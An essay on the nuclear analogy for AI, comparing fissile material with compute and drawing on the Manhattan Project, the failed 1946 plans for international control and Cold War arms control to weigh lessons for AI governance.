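# The nuclear analogy for AI: what nuclear history does and does not teach

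## Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons

People who use the nuclear analogy for AI draw on the history of nuclear technology to reach conclusions about how artificial intelligence will develop or how governments should control it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states renounced nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, and no one has used one in war since 1945.

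People who argue about AI draw on nearly every part of this history. How well it supports their arguments depends on whether AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that mattered. The simplest comparison to start with is between what it takes to make a bomb and what it takes to make an AI model.

### What goes into a bomb and what goes into a model

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, so a state must either raise that share in an enrichment plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges, or run uranium through a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. The state also needs a working design and people who can build it, but the material is the harder part because the basic principles have been public for decades.

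Developers create a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, through a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process a vast amount of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, until its outputs are good. Training requires chips, electricity, data, training algorithms and skilled people. The processing power that the chips supply is called compute.

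*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) finds one real similarity between making nuclear weapons and developing AI, which is that both depend on finite physical inputs that few actors hold. It estimates that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. But while physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, no one has found a comparable minimum for compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance.

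A finished bomb and a finished AI model differ much more than their inputs do. A bomb is a heavy object in one place. It explodes once, it needs an aircraft or missile to deliver it, and each additional bomb requires more fissile material. A model's weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost, and the copies can run on different machines at the same time. Running a model also takes chips, though far fewer than training it. Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, whereas a developer who has openly released a model can do very little to stop its spread. Users can also remove the model's safety restrictions cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

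### How common the comparison is

The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such ...". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, went further and urged the field to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

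The statement compares the size of two dangers and does not describe how either would unfold. Critics have still objected to the image it suggests. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a better comparison is nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of global disruption that could follow a nuclear war, because AI is more likely to upset social systems gradually than to strike all at once.

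Governments also use the comparison to call for speed, citing the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first nuclear bombs. In November 2024, as MeriTalk reported, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation. The following February, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) then described a national effort to apply AI to science as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

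Others look to the institutions created after the bomb. Three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has backed a similar body. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a candidate to succeed him wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons. Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over all of them.

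### What scholars have done with it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the academic literature. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She also checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. The 43 remaining works show how scholars use nuclear history, but not how many reject the analogy,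 because her criteria favour scholars who think there is something to learn from it.

Hatz sorts the works into three groups by the problem they address. The first covers the years around 1945, when scientists could see that a bomb was possible but statesmen had no settled way of dealing with it. Writers in this group disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace judges that the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success at best, while Toby Ord stresses how thoroughly Soviet spies got through wartime security. The second group covers rivalry between great powers and draws on ideas such as deterrence and the restriction of key materials. The third covers international institutions and treaties. Its favourite model is the IAEA, and its recurring difficulty is verification, which means checking whether parties keep an agreement.

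The remaining papers say little about bombs and compare AI companies with the operators of nuclear power stations, and often with airlines and drug makers as well. From nuclear safety law they take the rule that a developer must show, before going ahead, that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance. From nuclear liability law they take rules that make the operator liable for an accident, cap that liability and require insurance. They also propose that developers decide beforehand which mishaps count as reportable incidents. Hatz finds this literature "quite optimistic". There is reason for that optimism, because a country can license a dangerous industry without rival states having to trust each other, and the argument holds whether or not AI is a weapon.

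The 43 works give much the same reasons for the comparison. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, both can transform societies, both have peaceful and harmful uses, and states regard both as strategically vital. Often the argument rests on the scale of the possible harm, since history offers few other cases of a technology that could kill on a global scale. The works also list much the same differences. AI is software, it changes faster than nuclear technology did, and outsiders find it harder to monitor. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

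Hatz also notices that earlier studies tended to focus on the 1940s, while more recent ones more often discuss the treaties and agencies of later decades. She suspects that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can publish on it.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon

The most common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it has many uses across the whole economy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, bases its case on this objection. Nuclear fission has civilian uses, but it matters in world politics because of weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. By contrast, most uses of AI will be commercial, and even most military uses will be things like decision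 support.

The commentary gives two further differences. AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an input that a group of states can keep from everyone else. And a country either has the bomb or does not, so even a crude, old weapon changes how others treat it, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. The commentary concludes that the nonproliferation system is in effect an export cartel, and that a cartel needs something outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

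Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a usable line between peaceful and military work, while AI does not. This may be the most important difference for a regulator. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has agreements of roughly this kind with nearly fifty countries. But an AI model that helps chemists find drugs can also be used to find nerve agents.

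This is a strong argument against copying nuclear institutions wholesale. It is weaker against people whose concern is superintelligence, because AI Frontiers concedes that such a breakthrough might give its maker a lasting lead, and having it or not would then matter a great deal. Having a wide range of uses also doesn't make a technology's worst uses less harmful.

Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ but denies that this makes the comparison useless, because most authors in her review are not simply copying the nuclear case. Some borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for instance, adapt nuclear deterrence into a proposal that states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. Gibbons similarly compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a company head's power to release a model. The harm from a release comes later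 and through other people's misuse, but the worry about so much depending on one person applies to both.

Other authors look for warnings in what failed with nuclear technology, or in what worked there but would fail with AI. Still others use nuclear history to widen the range of policies people will discuss. Serious statesmen in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international body, so a comparable idea for AI cannot be dismissed as unthinkable.

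The last of these uses depends least on the analogy, and it also proves the least, because the fact that people once considered a bold plan is not evidence of whether such a plan would work. Warnings require more of the analogy than Hatz allows. If a plan failed in 1946 because of a rivalry between two powers, its failure is a warning for AI only where a similar rivalry exists. If inspections worked because uranium is hard to hide, the warning that they will not work for AI depends on chips or software being easier to hide. In both cases the reader has to know what caused the nuclear outcome, which a list of general similarities and differences does not explain.

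### A test for a historical lesson

Causes are hard to establish from a single history. In her review, Hatz cites Ord's observation that history has no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the NPT and count the nuclear states at the end. She also cites Allan Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi, who point to the sample of one and to possible biases in the surviving record. Eighty years without nuclear war might reflect sound policy or luck, and we can't tell which from survival alone.

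A reader can test each claimed lesson by naming the nuclear outcome, identifying the conditions that produced it, and checking whether AI meets those conditions. The following sections apply this test. People can often dispute which conditions produced an outcome, but they will then at least be arguing about causes.

One simple version of the analogy is that few states got the bomb, so few will get advanced AI. Ten states have built the bomb in eighty years, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its small arsenal. At least three conditions helped keep the number low. Making fissile material takes large, costly plants that other governments can often detect. States that have bombs rarely hand them over, and one that did would have fewer left. Most countries could also forgo the bomb without giving up much else, since they kept their access to nuclear power and their economies were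 otherwise unaffected.

AI partly meets the first condition. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips from a few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation that inspectors could detect, smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese firms will eventually close the manufacturing gap. AI does not meet the second condition. A developer can share its model's weights and still have them, companies profit from wide use, and Klyman and Piliero found that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. AI also does not meet the third condition, because it is a general-purpose technology, and a country that renounced it would be giving up something more like electricity than a warhead.

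The nuclear record gives some support to the claim that few states will be able to train the most capable models, as long as the chip supply stays narrow. It gives no support to the claim that few will possess powerful AI. The first claim matters more to someone worried about a decisive military lead, since last year's model may count for little against the newest one. The second matters more to someone worried about terrorists, who could use the first free model that is good enough for their purposes, and that model stays just as dangerous when better ones exist.

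## The Manhattan Project and the failed plan for international control

In the 1940s the United States built the atomic bomb in a secret crash programme and then, within a year of using it, offered to hand it over to an international authority. The Soviet Union turned the offer down. People who want their country to develop AI faster cite the programme, while those who want to put AI under international control cite the offer.

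### From fission to the Soviet bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In such a reaction each step sets off more than one further step, so a few neutrons could release the energy of a vast number of atoms. He secretly patented the idea the following year. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. Katja Grace is less sure of his motive in her case study of Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), he may have wanted the military to notice the idea, and the patent achieved neither aim.

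When news of fission spread in January 1939, Szilárd asked other physicists not to publish their findings. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and in April it published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials met in secret to discuss fission and started a project in the war office. Grace holds that the French paper led several powers to begin weapons programmes. Szilárd later prevented the publication of Fermi's work on graphite, a material useful in reactors, and of another physicist's article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. Grace thinks his efforts probably slowed Germany down, though this may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons.

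Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but for three years the American effort was run by what Ord calls a badly run committee with few resources. Its head filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists. The effort became serious in September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an army officer, took charge. Over the next three years the programme spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. Groves's teams tried every method of enriching uranium simultaneously and developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Roughly two-thirds of the money went towards building plants.

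The Americans had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Ord finds it puzzling that they did so little to check. They sent intelligence teams ahead of the troops only after the Normandy landings of June 1944, and those teams learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. Its leaders had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort. The Americans continued their project and used the bomb against Japan.

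Soviet intelligence did far better. By September 1941 it had a summary of the British report, about when American scientists saw the findings. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to some 3,000 pages, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. American officials, who had badly overestimated the German programme earlier in the decade, badly underestimated the Soviet one. Groves had usually said that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

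### The calls for a second Manhattan Project

In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined, according to MeriTalk, as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea to his colleagues, expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, noting that the original project also ran on contracts with industry. He wanted the United States to assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. He accepted that AGI carried risks but preferred that the American government have it before the Chinese government did.

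Energy secretary Chris Wright made much the same case in February 2025. Outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he praised the wartime scientists for building a bomb in two and a half years and called AI the next such race, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. At Oak Ridge, where wartime plants had enriched uranium, he helped launch a session for more than 1,000 of his department's scientists and OpenAI's staff. He said it was "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race", according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 uses the comparison more modestly, because applying AI to science does not depend on reaching AGI before China.

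The history gives advocates of a race one good argument, which is that a government that suspects a decisive technology is within reach can lose years to a committee that files reports away. The government's commitment to the bomb changed in September 1942 without any sudden change in the physics, and three years later the country had two working types of bomb. The commissioners also don't need proof that China is racing. If whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage, even a modest chance that China will win is a reason to hurry.

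Roosevelt's advisers reasoned in the same way about Germany. They may have been right to, given what they knew, but Germany was not rushing to build a bomb, and the American bomb then led Stalin to speed up his own programme. An American AGI project would also risk hastening a Chinese one. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how hard China would pursue AGI anyway, which Kuiken says the United States cannot count on knowing.

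Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a race programme would give it less of both. She does find the comparison useful in explaining her worry about one person deciding alone to launch nuclear weapons or release an AI system. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to order a nuclear first strike, most Americans are uneasy about that power, and some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision.

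The Manhattan Project bears out her worry. Groves controlled access to information, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he won arguments by telling opponents they did not know the facts. He persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so people who did not know about the effort could not judge whether he was right. The director of a classified AGI project would have similar power over what a president believed about China's progress.

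### Whether AI can have a Manhattan Project

Groves's project had a product everyone could recognise. Once scientists understood fission, they could describe the bomb they wanted, list the steps to build it and tell from a single test whether they had succeeded. Ord separates the work into "insight", such as working out how to set off a plutonium bomb, and "grind", the steady industrial labour of producing the fissile material. Governments are good at paying for grind, and enriching uranium took a great deal of it.

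AI research has no such endpoint. Developers can build more data centres, but nobody knows which further ideas AGI requires, if any. People who agree on the commission's definition could still disagree about whether a given system met it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a state can reliably strike back after an attack, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. A country that reached AGI would therefore still have strong reasons to continue, and so would its rival. This objection is weaker if AGI would quickly give its owner a decisive and lasting lead, because the race would then have an endpoint. The case for a new Manhattan Project relies on that assumption much more than on the history.

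The difference in who pays is easier to measure. Ord puts the cost of the bomb programme at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, which is roughly $40 billion at today's prices. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon alone plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion that year, more than fifteen times the cost of the whole bomb programme. Not all of it is for AI. But their planned spending is more than 2 per cent of American output, while the bomb programme took only about 0.4 per cent even in 1944, its most expensive year. Before 1942 the bomb lacked funding on a scale that only a government would then risk, and AI already has funding on that scale from companies.

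Private money also makes AI harder to stop, as the economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He describes an industry that runs on greed, junk bonds and improvised financial engineering, and repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Kuiken is right that the wartime project used contractors, but the government owned the plants and the bombs, and no contractor could sell a bomb to the public. An AI company under government contract would presumably want to keep its other customers.

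The government can still restrict AI companies, however. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. These actions gave officials some control over who could use finished models, but an export-control order does not confer the power Groves had to decide what his laboratories worked on, whom they hired and what they told each other.

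### How much time secrecy can buy

Some people have suggested that a leading AI developer could build powerful systems first, then use its lead over competitors to work on safety just before those systems reached general intelligence. Ord cites Soviet espionage to argue that this plan would fail. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, he expects key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would be close behind, so researchers have to work on safety alongside capability.

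Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union managed this. It had unusual help from foreigners who believed in communism, often refused payment, and were passing secrets to what was then a wartime ally. He replies that a belief in open technology might motivate AI researchers in a similar way.

A more serious difficulty with using the nuclear case is that a stolen bomb design still had to be built. The Soviet Union learned about the plutonium route in 1943 and received the detailed bomb design in October 1945, but it did not test a bomb until 1949 because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Despite the leaks, the United States kept a four-year lead, which would be a long time for AI safety work. Whether an AI developer would have a similar lead depends on what leaks. A rival that stole only a training method would still need chips and time to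 use it, but one that stole the weights would have the finished model and could run it at once. Ord's conclusion therefore holds more firmly for AI than his own evidence shows, at least where rivals already have enough chips.

Grace's findings on Szilárd concern a looser form of secrecy, in which scientists agree among themselves to stay quiet. One team's refusal was enough to break the agreement. Rival physicists also had the same idea soon after one another, with Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thinking of the chain reaction within about a week of fission becoming public. A similar agreement among AI companies would face both problems, and the companies would also have commercial reasons to publish and release their work. Still, Szilárd's record suggests that keeping particular results secret can delay a rival somewhat even after the basic idea is public.

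Secrecy can also fail when people notice what is missing. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. In August 1945, Groves allowed an official public account of the project, partly to make clear what remained secret. The first edition mentioned a fault that had affected the reactors, and his staff cut the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and found the missing sentence.

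### The plan to give the bomb away

Some of the people who built the bomb concluded that secrecy could not protect anyone for long. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate common control. He came away from Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him as a possible security risk.

The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer was its leading technical adviser. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone would not work. If states kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would always be looking for cheats among people doing permitted work. The committee proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development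 Authority, should own everything dangerous. It would run the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, operate the plants that made bomb material and carry out research, including on weapons. States could run power stations under licence from the authority, using fuel that the committee wrongly believed could be made useless for bombs.

In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Summerscales (2026) stresses that the authority had to be at the forefront of nuclear science, because one that only policed others would not recognise new threats. The committee also planned for the arrangement to break down. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that if governments seized those on their soil, none would gain a decisive advantage.

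The order in which each side would give things up was harder to settle. Under the report, both countries would first disclose information and then hand over their facilities, both in stages. The United States would surrender its bombs last, and the report gave no date for it to stop making new ones. American officials wanted protection in case the Soviet Union backed out, but Soviet leaders thought the Americans would learn the location of every Soviet mine and plant while still adding to their own arsenal.

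Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch toughened it. He wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, with nothing comparable from the Americans in return. He left much of the mining and refining to private industry. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium supply, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

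The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied in June 1946 with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament before inspection. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch concentrated on the veto, although critics such as Acheson told him it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from going to war. The UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

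### Why it failed, and whether it would fail for AI

Summerscales writes that the Soviet Union was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version, which suggests that fairer terms might have worked. Oppenheimer dismissed the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe disagree. They conclude that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan, though they admit that the Soviet side is less well documented.

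Many American officials were half-hearted about international control, since they had shrunk their army and wanted the bomb to defend Europe. Stalin was equally reluctant. He had committed himself to a bomb after August 1945, did not greatly fear an arms race and refused to admit foreign inspectors. The UN was full of American allies, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the Americans where to bomb. Better diplomacy could not have removed that problem. Because Stalin made his decision before either plan existed, this explanation of the failure is more convincing than one that blames Baruch.

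A similar plan for AI might put the largest data centres under international ownership. Hatz notes that some researchers have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for emerging technologies. Some causes of the 1946 failure would not recur. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal would have been easier if the two powers had been equally strong, and the United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Today's powers also know more about each other.

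The inspection problem would recur with AI, because inspectors who could see what a data centre was computing might also learn military and commercial secrets. International ownership would also be harder, because companies own the chips, use them for thousands of ordinary purposes and would expect compensation. Chips are scarce for now, but that may not last. In 1946 most people thought uranium was rare enough to control at the mine, and within a decade prospectors had found it to be common.

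### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe also ask how such a radical plan became official American policy. In late 1945, many people expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next big war. The last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already founding new institutions, and the atomic scientists used their great prestige to campaign for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can together make governments consider proposals they would normally find naive, but that their support may be shallow. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima.

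Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales's article whether AI is now in "September 1945". In one respect it is, since prominent scientists are again warning the world about their own work. But much of their warning concerns systems that do not yet exist, so other experts can dispute it. By September 1945, nobody could dispute what a bomb did to a city. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised the public mainly because it was useful. No single AI accident or attack has since shown people a comparable danger, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that future technologies might not demonstrate their dangers before governments had to decide how to control them.

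It is also doubtful that such a shock would help. Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, and he expanded his programme at once. The bombing also led people to consider violence as well as cooperation. Several American generals favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten such a war. A frightening demonstration of AI could persuade governments to negotiate, but it could also convince them to build faster or to attack a rival's data centres.

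## The Cold War arms race and the attempts to limit it

For a quarter of a century after the Baruch Plan failed, no treaty capped the number of nuclear weapons the United States or the Soviet Union could build. The two governments began signing treaties that limited their arsenals in 1972, but world stocks did not peak until 1986, at about 70,000 warheads. People who write about AI treat the build-up as a warning and find some hope in the treaties.

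### How an arms race feeds itself

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Neither side has to want a war. Each sees weapons that the other might use, can't be sure of the other's intentions and builds more to be safe, which gives the other side the same reason to build. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described the process with two equations, in which *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of arms:

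d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* and *h* measure the grievances that would make it arm anyway. The build-up settles at some level if *ab* is larger than *kl*, and keeps accelerating if *kl* is larger.

In Richardson's model, each country knows how many weapons the other has, but around 1960 the Americans didn't know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1957 the Soviet Union had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The next year, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs as early as 1961. By 1960 they had lowered their forecasts for mid-1961 to between 50 and 200, with the Air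 Force giving the highest figure. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that a "missile gap" had opened up. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, when the true number was about four.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. Kennedy's officials soon knew that the United States was ahead, but they still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

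The rest of the Cold War fits the spiral less well. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had mostly been too low, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen. Domestic interests also mattered, since the Air Force, which gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, stood to receive many of the American missiles.

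Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time resembles the reasoning behind the missile gap. American AI companies, like the Air Force, can benefit from a frightening estimate of a rival. But anyone can download and test many Chinese models, whereas nobody in Washington could inspect a Soviet missile in 1960. The risk of a similar overestimate is greatest for models that companies or armed forces do not release.

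### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that an AI arms race existed. Scharre studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Political scientists generally use the term for rivals that increase their military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other, and he argued that military AI did not meet that definition. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, less than 1 per cent of its budget. He also argued that armed forces use AI much as they use computers, to improve many things they already do, rather than as a weapon they can stockpile.

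In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a broader competition to adopt AI. Companies develop most AI and sell it widely, so a country's advantage depends on how well its institutions use it, as well as on its data, chips and skilled people. Spending has since risen sharply, but most of the money still comes from companies seeking customers, so his objection to the term "arms race" holds up fairly well. The objection would matter less if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting lead.

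Scharre's worry about safety does not depend on the definition. If commanders believe that a rival is about to field a new AI system, they may shorten the testing of their own. The rival may then do the same, leaving both with systems that fail in conditions nobody tested. As with the missile gap, this can happen even if the belief is false. The US armed forces already face pressure to adopt AI quickly. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" in January 2026, and that Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, wants the armed forces to deploy new models "within 30 days of public release".

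### When arms control succeeds

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaties capping their long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of shorter-range missiles, and later treaties cut the long-range arsenals. The world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

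Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the mixed record of arms control agreements by how desirable and how feasible they are. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which includes both the suffering it causes and its power to destabilise a crisis. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have banned only chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are much more useful to those who have them. Scharre and Lamberth's longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), calls military value the most important influence on desirability.

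The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it, whether others can check, and how many countries have to agree. An early ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically violating it. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an agreement matters little. States mostly keep to limits because they fear that others will answer a violation in kind.

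They think a ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a 19th-century ban on industrialisation, but that states could restrict particular uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on this use is highly desirable, since a mistaken launch could be catastrophic and few leaders would want to give up the decision. Only the nine nuclear states would have to agree, and any of them could comply by keeping people in charge. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

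The rule is not entirely clear, because an AI system that warns a president of an attack could shape the decision without making it. Outsiders also have almost no way to check the software in a country's command system. The agreement may last anyway, because a government that secretly broke it would bear most of the risk itself. That incentive would not protect a ban on AI that chooses targets for drones, because breaking such a ban could win battles.

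### Norms and experts

Matthijs Maas, then a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen, draws three lessons from nuclear history in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). One is that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but the actual number stayed far lower. Sweden, for example, worked towards a bomb for years, then gave up the idea and signed the NPT. Many governments came to believe that having a bomb would damage their standing.

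Norms were only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. The United States also protected many of the countries that could have built them, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop when they tried. A norm against certain military uses of AI would probably need similar support from powerful states. Its supporters would also have to persuade governments to give up software that their rivals could adopt unnoticed, since no test explosion would reveal it.

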